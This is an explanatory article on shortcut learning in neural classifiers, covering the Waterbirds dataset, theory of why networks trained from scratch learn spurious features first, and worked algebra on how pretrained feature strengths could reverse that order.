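# How pretrained representations change whether shortcuts are learned first

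## What does it mean for a shortcut to be learned first?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that learns from labelled examples to assign labels to pictures. In a picture of a gull, machine-learning researchers call the bird's body a core feature, because it defines the class and stays predictive on new pictures. Most photographs of gulls also contain water, and a network can score well by using the water instead. The water is a spurious feature, or shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data but not in general. A network that relies on it fails on a gull in a car park.

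A common account of this failure is that networks learn the shortcut before they learn the core feature. Researchers formed that account largely by studying networks trained from random weights. Most networks today start from weights pretrained on other data, and those weights may encode both the bird and the water before training on the new task begins. Whether these networks still learn the shortcut first depends partly on what "learned" means, and the word can mean at least three things here.

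### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the dataset that most of this research uses in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of an existing photograph collection, sorted the species into waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) and landbirds (everything else), and pasted each bird onto a new background of either water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background and 5% on the other.

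Each combination of bird and background is a group. The background matches the bird in the majority groups but not in the minority groups.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | majority |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | minority |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | minority |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | majority |

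Background and bird agree in 4,555 of the 4,795 images. That share, 95%, is the correlation strength, usually written λ.

Some papers attach the wrong labels to the same four counts. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists the 3,498 images as waterbirds on water and the 56 as landbirds on water. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives the counts in an order that implies the same. In the original paper, the smallest group is waterbirds on land, with 56 images. If those are 5% of the waterbirds, there are about 1,100 waterbirds, and 1,057 is the only count in the table that fits the number on water. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) uses the correct labels. The swap matters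 when reasoning about errors because it reverses which class is rare.

Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average loss over the training examples, where the loss on an example is large if the network assigns the right label a low probability. The average counts every example equally, whatever its group, and the 56 waterbirds on land are just over 1% of the examples. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the training images right and every minority image wrong.

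Average accuracy hides this, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest test accuracy over all groups. It is zero for the background-only classifier. Sagawa and colleagues also split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set (2,225 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each), because accuracy measured on only a few waterbirds on land would be mostly noise.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and linear probes

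Work on Waterbirds rarely starts from random weights. Like most others, Hill and colleagues start with a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a very large collection of images of everyday objects and animals. This earlier training is called pretraining. The network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called a representation of the picture, and a final linear layer computes weighted sums of those numbers to choose a label. To fine-tune the network for a new task, researchers replace the final layer and continue training all or most of the weights on the new data. Fine-tuning on Waterbirds therefore starts with a new final layer and pretrained weights in the earlier layers.

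A linear probe is a new linear classifier trained on a frozen network's representations to test what information they contain. For instance, a probe might be trained to tell pictures of waterbirds from pictures of landbirds. The pictures must be group-balanced, with equal numbers for each combination of bird and background, or the probe could score well by using the background. The feature's decodability is the probe's accuracy on new balanced pictures. High decodability means that a weighted sum of the representation's values can recover the information, but the network's own last layer may not use it.

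### Three meanings of "first"

On one reading, a shortcut is learned first if it becomes decodable before the intended feature does. This definition concerns only the representation. It suits a network trained from scratch, where the useful features have yet to form. In a pretrained network, both features may be highly decodable before fine-tuning begins, in which case neither becomes decodable first during fine-tuning.

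"Learned first" can also mean that the network's predictions depend on the background before they depend on the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that the background can override the bird in a network's predictions even when the bird is easy to decode from its features. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM and reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%. A network trained on data with no correlation between bird and background scored only slightly higher on the grey images, at 94.7%. Even when the training set had no minority images, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.4% on ordinary images to 94% on grey ones.

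Such a gap can also appear without pretraining. The same researchers trained smaller networks on pictures made of two stacked images. The top image, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the shortcut, and the bottom image was the core feature. When the two always agreed in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. In two of the three versions of the task, a linear classifier fitted to the network's representation could still identify the bottom image well.

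The last reading is that, early in training, the network misclassifies minority examples in the training set because of the shortcut. This initially agrees with the claim about predictions, but the two can differ later. After one epoch of fine-tuning (one pass through the data), Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 7.1% on the training images and 6.7% on the test images. After 300 epochs, the network classified every training image correctly, including those from minority groups, but worst-group test accuracy was still only 60.0%. Large networks can memorise a few hundred exceptions without learning the rule that would explain them, and this one apparently kept much of its reliance on the background.

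A network can also get minority images wrong for reasons other than the shortcut. Landbirds make up 77% of the training set, so a network that leans towards answering "landbird" will get many waterbirds on land wrong even if it ignores the background. The one-epoch results suggest that the shortcut was not the only source of error. Average training accuracy was 86.2%, so the network got roughly 660 images wrong. Only 240 training images are in the minority groups, so more than 400 of the errors must have been on majority images, which a network that simply followed the background would have got right.

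### A small invented case

Suppose a pretrained network represents each picture with two numbers. The first is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second is +3 for a water background and −3 for a land background. Both are always accurate, so the network encodes the core feature, the bird type, perfectly from the start. The background has more feature strength, meaning a larger signal in the representation. The two numbers stay fixed, and we train only the last layer, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and predicts "waterbird" if the sum is positive. Both weights start at zero. The background matches the bird in 95 of the 100 training pictures.

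Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly shifting each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. At the first step all the sums are zero, so every picture counts equally. All 100 pictures push the bird weight the right way, for a total push of 100. On the background weight, 95 pictures push one way and five push back, which leaves 90, and because the background signal is three times as large, the total push is 270. The background weight is then 2.7 times as large as the bird weight. It also multiplies a number three times as large, so the background counts for 8.1 times as much as the bird in the final sum. The network now classifies everything on water as a waterbird and gets the five minority pictures wrong.

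If training continues, the 95 correctly classified pictures affect the weights less and less because their loss is already small. The five misclassified pictures keep raising the bird weight and lowering the background weight. The bird number separates the classes without error, so the predictions eventually match the bird.

The shortcut was learned first as judged by the network's predictions and errors, but not by decodability, since a probe could have read both features perfectly before the first step. The answer also depends on the sizes of the signals. If the bird has the ±3 signal and the background has the ±1, the bird outweighs the background by ten to one after one step. The network then gets every minority picture right from that point on, even though the correlation in the data is still 95%.

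The case simplifies a synthetic example from Idrissi and colleagues, in which the spurious feature has four times the scale of the core feature. Their version also includes 1,200 dimensions of noise. An ERM classifier trained on their version uses the spurious feature for the majority examples and the noise to memorise the minority ones, much as the fully trained Waterbirds network seems to have done.

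### Two measures of feature learning

To follow a network through training one needs numbers for what it predicts from and what it encodes. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, supply a pair that later comparisons can use. The simpler one is the correlation between the network's predictions and a feature, measured on group-balanced data:

correlation = (share of pictures where prediction and feature agree) − (share where they disagree)

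The correlation equals twice the accuracy minus one, so 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance and −1 means the network always gives the opposite answer. The core correlation compares the network's predictions with the bird, and the spurious correlation compares them with the background.

If a network tested on a balanced set of pictures has accuracy A where background and bird agree and accuracy D where they disagree, its core correlation is A + D − 1. Its spurious correlation is A − D, because each correct answer on a disagreeing picture goes against the background. A network with A = 98% and D = 70% has a core correlation of 0.68 and a spurious correlation of 0.28. The two correlations can never add up to more than 1, so the more closely the predictions follow one feature, the less closely they can follow the other.

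The other measure is the decoded correlation. At the end of each epoch, Qiu and colleagues take up to 2,000 pictures from a group-balanced validation set, record the network's representation of each, and fit a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) to predict a feature from those representations. They then compute the correlation between the classifier's predictions and the feature on a second batch of pictures. This in effect refits the last layer and leaves the rest of the network unchanged, which is also the idea behind a repair method called Deep Feature Reweighting. They fit separate classifiers for the core and spurious features, so both decoded correlations can be close to 1 at the same time.

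In the invented case, the predictions after one step have a core correlation of 0 and a spurious correlation of 1, while both decoded correlations are 1 throughout. A decoded core correlation far above the core correlation indicates that the network encodes the bird but predicts from the background.

Small differences in these numbers mean little on Waterbirds. The standard validation set has only 133 waterbirds on each background, so a fully balanced sample has 532 pictures, 266 for fitting and 266 for testing. At 90% accuracy, the standard error of the correlation is about 0.04. Neither measure can be used to detect memorisation, since both use held-out pictures. That requires counting errors on the training set separately for each group.

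### Why the order matters

Group labels take a lot of work to collect, because somebody has to mark the background of every training picture. Many methods therefore try to do without them, and treat a network's early mistakes as a sign of minority membership. This is called group inference. The best-known example, *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), briefly trains a first network, the identification model, with ERM. It then collects the training examples that network gets wrong, the error set, and gives them extra weight when training a second network. The method depends on a period of training when the background drives the predictions and the network has not yet memorised the exceptions. Liu and colleagues cap the number of training steps because a network that fits every example leaves an empty error set. A pretrained network that relied on the bird from the first epoch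 would also undermine the method, because its mistakes would be on pictures that are hard for reasons unrelated to the background. Even a modest delay in learning the shortcut seems to hurt. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, found that group inference methods had trouble identifying the groups when networks learned the shortcut later in training, even though they still learned it before the core feature.

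## Why do networks trained from scratch tend to learn the shortcut first?

The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent from random weights to fit simple patterns before complicated ones. A stretch of blue water is a simpler visual pattern than the shape of a gull, so the network learns the water first. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues that shows how strong this bias can be. Each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or a truck, like the stacked images in the previous section, and each half perfectly predicted the label. The networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit and didn't change when the photograph was swapped for another. Neither larger networks nor several standard remedies helped.

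The meaning of "simple" is less clear. *Position* (2026) separates a bias towards simple statistics (networks learn differences between class averages before correlations) from a bias towards smooth functions. It also raises the possibility that the real bias is towards patterns that are common in the training data, which happen to be simple ones. Qiu and colleagues instead rank features by difficulty, measured by how long gradient descent takes to learn them, and they built a dataset in which they can set that difficulty directly.

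### The Boolean dataset

Each example in the dataset is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1. The core feature is a function of c of these numbers and defines the label. The shortcut is a function of s other numbers, and the rest are noise. Qiu and colleagues draw the examples so that the two functions agree with probability λ, the correlation strength.

In the cleanest version, both functions are parities. A parity is the product of its coordinates, so the parity of (−1, +1, −1, −1) is −1. The number of coordinates is its degree. Flipping any one coordinate flips the answer, so someone who knows all but one of them knows nothing about the result. Parities get exponentially harder for gradient descent to learn as the degree grows.

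Qiu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on a degree-10 core feature and a degree-4 shortcut, with λ = 0.9. They supplied fresh examples throughout, so the network could not memorise exceptions. The network's predictions first came to match the shortcut, continued to do so for a while, and later came to match the core feature.

### Why the simpler parity has the larger gradient

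The gradient already favors the shortcut at the first step. A hidden unit whose weights are all +1, for example, adds up the coordinates and passes the sum on if it is positive, so it is active when most of the coordinates are +1. The network's output starts at zero for every input, so every example counts equally. The gradient on the weight of coordinate j is therefore proportional to the average of the label times coordinate j over the examples that activate the unit.

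If coordinate j is part of the parity that defines the label, multiplying the label by coordinate j cancels that coordinate and leaves the product of the parity's other coordinates. The gradient is therefore large if this product correlates with the majority vote that activates the unit. A single coordinate correlates noticeably with the vote, a product of three only weakly, and a product of nine hardly at all.

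Write ξ(k) for the correlation between the majority vote and a product of k coordinates. For small odd k, its size falls by a factor of order n with every two coordinates added. Compared with a noise coordinate, the extra gradient has these sizes:

shortcut coordinate: (λ − ½) × [ξ(s − 1) − ξ(s + 1)]

core coordinate: ½ × [ξ(c − 1) − ξ(c + 1)]

The factor λ − ½ reduces the shortcut's extra gradient because the shortcut agrees with the label only part of the time. At λ = ½, the extra gradient is zero. But a modest difference in degree easily makes up for this reduction. With 21 coordinates, a shortcut of degree 4, a core feature of degree 10, and λ = 0.9, the formulas give the shortcut an extra gradient about 16 times that of the core feature.

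### How a learned shortcut slows the core feature

Now suppose that one part of the network has learned the shortcut as well as possible, while the rest still outputs roughly zero. The network turns its output z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A predictor that uses only the shortcut does best by giving probability λ to the label the shortcut indicates, which corresponds to an output of log(λ/(1 − λ)) in that label's direction, or 2.94 at λ = 0.95.

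Each example contributes to the gradient for the rest of the network in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. Out of 100 examples at λ = 0.95, the 95 majority examples contribute 0.05 each and the five minority examples contribute 0.95 each. Each group contributes 4.75, for a total of 9.5. If the shortcut were uncorrelated with the label, the network would start from probability ½ on every example and the total would be 50. The core feature's gradient has therefore fallen to 9.5/50, or 19% of its normal size. In general, this fraction is 4λ(1 − λ).

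| Correlation strength λ | Output of the best shortcut-only predictor | Core gradient, as a share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 96% |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 36% |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 4% |

The two totals of 4.75 also explain why the network's reliance on the shortcut stays the same. Majority examples increase that reliance and minority examples reduce it equally, so their effects cancel. Both groups increase reliance on the core feature, so those effects add up, and the five minority examples supply half of the remaining signal.

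The experiments fit the shape of this curve. The time needed to learn the core feature barely changed until λ reached about 0.8, then rose steeply. With unlimited fresh data, the network still learned the core feature perfectly at λ = 0.99, so in this setting the shortcut only delays learning. With a limited dataset, the delay led to lower final performance. At high λ, the shortcut remained decodable after the network had learned the core feature, while at λ of about 0.6 it gradually faded.

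Qiu and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that training reaches the state from which the slowdown starts. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed a complete training run for one case, in which the core feature is a degree-2 parity and the shortcut is a single coordinate. At first both features grow geometrically in the network's weights, but the shortcut has a head start because the constant push that starts its growth is larger by a factor of about the square root of the number of coordinates. Once the shortcut is large, it suppresses the core feature's growth. Accuracy on the minority groups then tends to zero, even with enough data to learn the core feature if there were no shortcut.

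Their proof relies on a strong condition, that the minority share shrinks towards zero as the number of coordinates grows. When they kept the share fixed and large enough in simulations, the core feature eventually overtook the shortcut. They have only an idealised analysis of a single unit for this case, in which the shortcut settles at log(λ/(1 − λ)), the same value Qiu and colleagues derived.

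### When early outputs separate the groups

Group inference requires the network to learn the shortcut first and to behave differently on majority and minority examples early in training. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) proved when this difference arises in a two-layer network with random initial weights. In their model, each input is the sum of a core vector, a shortcut vector at right angles to it, and noise.

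Early in training such a network behaves almost like a linear model. The contribution of each feature to the output grows in proportion to the number of steps and to these quantities:

core feature: (length of core vector)² × (examples in the class) / n

shortcut: (length of shortcut vector)² × (K − k) / n

Here n is the number of training examples, K is the number of examples in one class that have the shortcut, and k is the number in the other class that have it. The same rule gives the factor of 8.1 in the previous section's invented case. At λ = 0.95, K − k is 0.9 times the class size, and 0.9 × 3² = 8.1.

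The core feature contributes equally to the output for every example in a class. The shortcut pushes majority examples towards their label and minority examples away from it, and the outputs separate nearly all examples by group as long as K exceeds k by more than the noise. A strong shortcut widens the gap.

This condition can hold even when every minority example is classified correctly. In the reversed version of the invented case, where the bird has the larger signal, the outputs for majority and minority pictures have sizes in the ratio 990 to 810 after one step. The error set is empty, but the groups can be separated perfectly by output size. A method that clusters outputs, such as the same paper's SPARE, can therefore work when a method that collects mistakes has no examples to collect.

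Later in training, the network relies on the shortcut under a different condition. Yang and colleagues define a feature's noise-to-signal ratio as the spread of its noise divided by the length of its vector, so a feature with a low ratio looks much the same in every example. By the end of the nearly linear phase, the core feature's contribution to the output on a majority example is at most about √2 × R_s/R_c, where R_s and R_c are the ratios for the shortcut and the core feature and the labels are +1 and −1. If the shortcut's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, the contribution is at most about 0.14. The network then classifies majority examples almost entirely by the shortcut, even if the core feature is the better predictor. The theorem also requires balanced classes and minority groups that make up a vanishing share of the data.

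Yang and colleagues checked this by training LeNet-5, a small image network, on coloured handwritten digits. Up to the second epoch, the network's output on the majority group depended almost entirely on colour.

### Predictivity and availability

These results mix two reasons for preferring a feature, which *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes as predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the training labels, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. Correlation strength concerns only predictivity, while the degree of a parity or the length of a vector concerns availability.

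Hermann and colleagues built synthetic data with two features whose predictivity and availability they could set independently. They made a feature more available by giving it a larger signal, or less available by passing it through random nonlinear layers. Some reliance on a correlated shortcut is statistically justified, so they compared each network with the best possible classifier and counted only the excess as bias. When the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, networks showed a clear bias towards the shortcut if its signal was 64 times as large. Deeper networks were more biased.

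Linear networks showed little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. An approximate theory of very wide two-layer networks predicts the same difference between linear and nonlinear networks. Hermann and colleagues measured what a network relies on after training, so their results are consistent with the invented case, where a purely linear layer relied on the background at first but on the bird by the end.

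They found the same pattern in images. A ResNet-18 trained to classify pictures by the colours of a circle and a square favoured whichever shape covered more pixels. When the shortcut shape was four times as large as the other, the network favoured it even when it was less predictive. On Waterbirds, making the bird larger, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour all raised accuracy on pictures where the bird and background don't match. None of these edits changes how often each type of bird appears with each background. Backgrounds are presumably common shortcuts partly because they fill most of the picture.

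Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on images with two features that predicted the label equally well. The networks usually came to represent the feature that was easier to decode linearly before training. How easily a feature can be decoded at that point depends mostly on the pixels and the architecture if the network's weights are random, but on what the network learned in pretraining if it is pretrained.

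### When the shortcut does not come first

Even without pretraining, the order can change. Qiu and colleagues repeated their experiment with staircase functions, which are sums of parities of increasing degree:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x_d

In a staircase task, the label is the sign of a sum of terms. Unlike in a parity task, the first coordinate alone gives some information about the label, and each term the network learns makes the next one easier to learn. Qiu and colleagues argue that this is closer to how networks learn real images, since the training curves are more similar.

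With a degree-7 shortcut, a degree-14 core feature and λ = 0.9, the network learned both features at the same time. This happened because the label has a correlation of 0.25 with the shortcut's first coordinate and 0.21 with the core feature's first coordinate, whereas both correlations would be zero in the parity task. Gradient descent can therefore start on both staircases at once, although the core feature's has twice as many steps. There was no period in which the predictions followed only the shortcut, which mistake-based group inference needs.

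The order can even reverse. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, analysed a two-layer convolutional network in which each feature has a strength β, the size of its signal in the image. Each feature's weight grows in proportion to its own square, so a small lead quickly becomes a large one. Their conditions are:

shortcut first if β_core³ < β_shortcut³ × (2λ − 1)

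core feature first if β_core > β_shortcut

At λ = 0.95, the network is guaranteed to learn the shortcut first if the shortcut is about 4% stronger than the core feature. At λ = 0.6, the shortcut has to be about 71% stronger for the same guarantee. If the core feature is stronger, the network learns it first regardless of how imbalanced the groups are. Deng and colleagues showed this for networks with random initial weights, so even without pretraining, whether the shortcut is learned first depends on the relative strength of the features in a particular dataset. They suggest that in Waterbirds the background is much easier to learn than the bird.

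The choice of optimizer also affects how strongly a network learns the shortcut. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a degree-8 staircase with a one-coordinate shortcut, again at λ = 0.9, using either plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or Adam, which rescales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients. At comparable training loss, the decoded core correlation was 0.51 with SGD and 0.87 with Adam, while the decoded spurious correlation was 0.78 with SGD and 0.36 with Adam. This fits the explanation that networks learn the shortcut first because its gradient is larger, since Adam removes much of the difference in gradient size.

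*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes a more extreme case in deep linear networks. Ordinary gradient descent learns the components of the task one at a time, starting with the strongest. An idealised version of the optimizer Muon learns them all at the same speed, so the weakest finish first because they have the least distance to cover.

The amount of data may also shift the order of preference. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. In this view, a complex feature takes longer to describe, so it improves compression only if it prevents enough errors, and it can prevent more errors when there are more training examples. They found that networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grew, in the same order as the best compressors.

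### Assumptions that pretraining breaks

These results depend most on the assumption that the initial weights are random. The comparison of gradients for two parities starts from hidden units that have no preference for any coordinate, and the separation theorem also assumes random initialization. In both, a feature is hard to learn because the network has to construct it from raw inputs. A pretrained network may already have constructed it. Recognising a bird from pixels may take a lot of computation, but if the representation contains a strong "waterbird" direction, the new last layer can use it at the first training step. The complexity of the bird in pixels is then of little use for predicting which feature the network will learn first.

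The proofs also concern small networks, nearly all with two layers. Qiu and colleagues saw similar dynamics in somewhat deeper networks, but a two-layer network trained from scratch is a poor model of a pretrained ResNet-50.

Finally, the theory assumes that the core feature and the shortcut don't overlap. They occupy separate coordinates in the Boolean dataset and are orthogonal in the model of Yang and colleagues. Pretraining doesn't guarantee this separation, because it shapes the representation for other tasks, and a unit that responds to webbed feet may also respond to water. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real features may overlap, though they found limited overlap on Waterbirds. When they refitted the last layer separately for each feature, 135 units carried substantial weight for the bird, 72 for the background and only six for both. Separate units may also change roles during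 training. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that at high learning rates, units dominated by the shortcut often did not stay that way.

The slowdown formula depends less on the weights being random. It applies whenever one part of a network already predicts as well as the shortcut allows and the rest contributes almost nothing, however the network reached that state. A pretrained network may never reach it, because the weight on a core feature it already encodes can start growing at the same time as the weight on the shortcut.

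## How could pretraining change the order?

When a pretrained network already encodes the core feature, whether it learns to use that feature before the shortcut depends mostly on how large a signal each has. For a simple network, a few lines of algebra give the exact condition.

### A race between two features

Freeze the network's features and train only a new last layer, with both weights starting at zero. The label y is +1 or −1. The representation holds two numbers: a_c × y for the core feature and a_s × s for the shortcut. Here s is also +1 or −1 and equals y in a share λ of the training examples, and a_c and a_s are the feature strengths. The network's output is

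z = w_c × a_c × y + w_s × a_s × s

and the logistic loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−yz)).

At the start z is zero for every example, so every example counts equally. The first step of gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the average of the label times the feature. For the core feature that average is a_c, because y × y is always 1. For the shortcut, y × s is +1 in a share λ of the examples and −1 in the rest, so the average is a_s × (2λ − 1). The output then multiplies each weight by the feature's strength a second time, so the early contributions grow in proportion to

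core feature: a_c²

shortcut: a_s² × (2λ − 1)

On majority examples the two contributions add up, and on minority examples they pull in opposite directions. The network therefore starts by getting minority examples wrong only if

a_s² × (2λ − 1) > a_c²

Suppose λ = 0.95, so that 2λ − 1 is 0.9. With a_s = 2 and a_c = 1, the shortcut leads by 3.6 to 1 and the network misclassifies every minority example. If pretraining raises a_c to 2 and changes nothing else, the core feature leads by 4 to 3.6 and the network classifies every minority example correctly. The training data and the decodability of the features are the same in both cases.

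The lead in the second case is small. The output has size 7.6 on majority examples but only 0.4 on minority ones, so noise in a real representation would still cause many minority examples to be misclassified. Pretraining would have to push the core feature well past the threshold to remove most minority examples from the error set.

The core feature leads if the ratio a_c/a_s exceeds the square root of 2λ − 1. This threshold is 0.45 at λ = 0.6, 0.77 at λ = 0.8 and 0.95 at λ = 0.95. It is below 1 whenever the data contain any minority examples, so in that case a core feature as strong as the shortcut leads.

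The squares in the condition come from plain gradient descent. Adam's first step moves both weights by about the same amount whatever the size of their gradients, so the contributions become a_c and a_s. The shortcut then leads by 2 to 1 in the first case and ties in the second. *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) makes the more general point that, depending on how the optimizer rescales gradients, the more harmful shortcut can have either a strong or a weak signal in the inputs.

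### The same condition in very wide networks

A recent theorem contains this inequality. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove that the shortcut's contribution initially grows faster than the core feature's if and only if

β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c

where α is the correlation strength, written λ here, and each β is a feature strength. Their network is so wide that it behaves throughout training like a linear model on fixed features, an idealisation called the neural tangent kernel regime. The kernel measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. They assume that it splits into a core part of size β_c and a shortcut part of size β_s. For the linear layer above, these sizes are exactly a_c² and a_s², which makes the worked example a special case of their model.

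Their theorem also describes the losses, which matter for group inference. When the condition holds, there is an initial period in which the loss at the average output is below log 2 (about 0.69, the loss from assigning both classes equal probability) for majority examples and above it for minority examples.

Fazla and Hashemi's proof requires separate sets of weights for the core feature and the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar offer some support for this, with preliminary evidence that a network eventually divides into one subnetwork for each feature when the minority share is fixed. But the proof requires this division from the first step, and a pretrained network may use the same units for both features. The proof also averages over random initial weights. Its condition applies exactly to pretrained features if the representation is frozen and a new last layer starts at zero. Applying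 it when the whole network trains is an extrapolation.

Fazla and Hashemi then let the strengths vary between examples. Suppose the average image has the strengths of the first case, 1 for the bird and 2 for the background. A minority image is then misclassified at first if 1.8 times its background strength exceeds its bird strength. A typical minority image is misclassified because 3.6 exceeds 1, but one with an indistinct background of strength 0.5 is classified correctly from the start because 0.9 is less than 1. Pretraining probably encodes some bird species much better than others, so the order could reverse for some minority images but not others in the same group.

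### Three possible outcomes

Pretraining can strengthen the core feature, the shortcut, or both. The table starts from the case where the shortcut leads by 3.6 to 1, again with λ = 0.95.

| Effect of pretraining | a_c | a_s | Core contribution | Shortcut contribution | Early predictions follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3.6 | the shortcut |
| Strengthens the core feature | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.6 | the core feature, narrowly |
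| Doubles both | 2 | 4 | 4 | 14.4 | the shortcut |
| Raises both to a similar level | 3 | 3.2 | 9 | 9.2 | neither clearly |
| Strengthens mainly the shortcut | 1 | 4 | 1 | 14.4 | the shortcut, by more |

Pretraining can reverse the order by strengthening the core feature. Pretraining on ImageNet might do this for Waterbirds, since ImageNet's categories include many kinds of bird. Pretraining on landscape recognition would more likely strengthen the background feature and reinforce the usual order. The outcome depends on both the pretraining and the task, so the same pretrained network could favour the core feature in one dataset and the shortcut in another.

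If pretraining strengthens both features, the effect on the order depends on how much it strengthens each one relative to the other. Doubling both doesn't change the order but makes both contributions grow four times as fast, so the network starts relying on the shortcut sooner and probably stops sooner. A method that stops the identification model after a fixed number of steps could miss this period. If pretraining brings both features to a similar strength, small differences between examples determine which ones the network gets wrong.

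Theory about the end of training also links reliance to pretrained strength. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analysed diagonal linear networks, in which each input feature passes through one hidden weight and one output weight, and the product of the two is the feature's coefficient. Many sets of coefficients fit the fine-tuning data equally well. In one regime, fine-tuning selects the set that minimises the sum over features of

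(coefficient after fine-tuning)² / |coefficient after pretraining|

Relying on a feature with four times the pretrained coefficient therefore adds only a quarter as much to the penalty. Anguita and colleagues did not study shortcuts, but their formula implies that if a core feature and a shortcut agree in every training example, minimising this penalty divides the network's reliance between them in proportion to their pretrained coefficients.

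In other regimes, such as when the new last layer starts with very large weights, pretraining makes no difference to the solution. Anguita and colleagues also prove a trade-off in which a network can't fully favour both pretrained features and solutions that use only a few features. So a strong pretrained core feature helps only under some initial conditions.

### Why predicting masked words might strengthen the core feature

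Language models such as BERT learn by masked language modelling, which means predicting hidden words in a text from the rest. Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, argued for the first outcome in these models, on the grounds that this training makes them less dependent on single-word shortcuts.

A hate speech classifier can score well by flagging every post that contains a word such as "gay" or "black", because these words are common in hateful posts. The core feature is the context, meaning the rest of the post. Chiang assumes that a text separates into the word and its context, that the word predicts the label well but imperfectly, and that the context determines the label completely.

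A model trained to predict masked words can compute from the context how likely a hidden word is. Chiang proves that if these probabilities are exact, they contain at least as much information about the label as the word does. Suppose half of all posts are hateful, a word appears in 90% of hateful posts and 10% of harmless ones, and the context helps predict the word only by revealing the label. The predicted probability is then 0.9 in every hateful context and 0.1 in every harmless one. It therefore separates the two classes perfectly, while the presence or absence of the word gives the right label only 90% of the time.

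A second theorem shows that a simple linear rule can learn the label from the predicted probability, and that as the number of examples grows, its error shrinks at the same rate as the error of a rule that learns from the word. In the derivation above, this means a_c has gone up, because pretraining has turned a complicated function of the context into a strong feature.

The theorem shows that such a learning rule exists, but gradient descent might not find it. In practice, people also fine-tune on unmasked sentences and never explicitly compute the predicted probability. Chiang also points out that a pretrained model predicts every word, and some of those predictions may depend on the shortcut word and be more informative than the useful one. Masking could then strengthen the shortcut as well. The argument doesn't cover shortcuts that involve several words or sentence structure.

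Chiang's experiments partly support the argument. In small artificial networks without pretraining, the weights on the shortcut at first grew faster than those on the context. After pretraining on the masked shortcut, the shortcut weights stopped growing within a few steps. With 500 possible contexts and a shortcut that was right 96% of the time, pretraining cut the average number of training steps a two-layer network needed from 1,953 to 857. Pretraining didn't help when the shortcut carried no information about the label.

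Chiang then trained BERT-style models on real posts and compared masking policies by their false positive rate, the share of harmless posts mentioning a minority identity that the model flags. The rate was 46.3% without pretraining and 32.5% when pretraining never masked the identity words. It fell to 25.7% when pretraining could mask those words but masked just as few words overall. Masking the shortcut, here the identity words, thus accounts for about a third of the improvement, and other effects of pretraining account for the rest. In a second task, finding names in text, masking the shortcut accounts for less than a fifth of the improvement on unfamiliar names.

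### What changes when the features move

The derivation kept the feature strengths fixed, but full fine-tuning changes them. Suppose a_c and a_s are trainable. The gradient on each strength is proportional to the last-layer weight that uses it, so neither strength changes on the first step, when those weights are zero. After that step, in the case where the shortcut leads, the shortcut's weight is 1.8 times the core feature's, and the next gradient on its strength is 1.8 × 0.9 = 1.62 times as large. In the reversed case, the core feature's strength gets the larger gradient, by 2 to 1.62. In this simple model, fine-tuning therefore starts by increasing the lead of whichever feature is already ahead.

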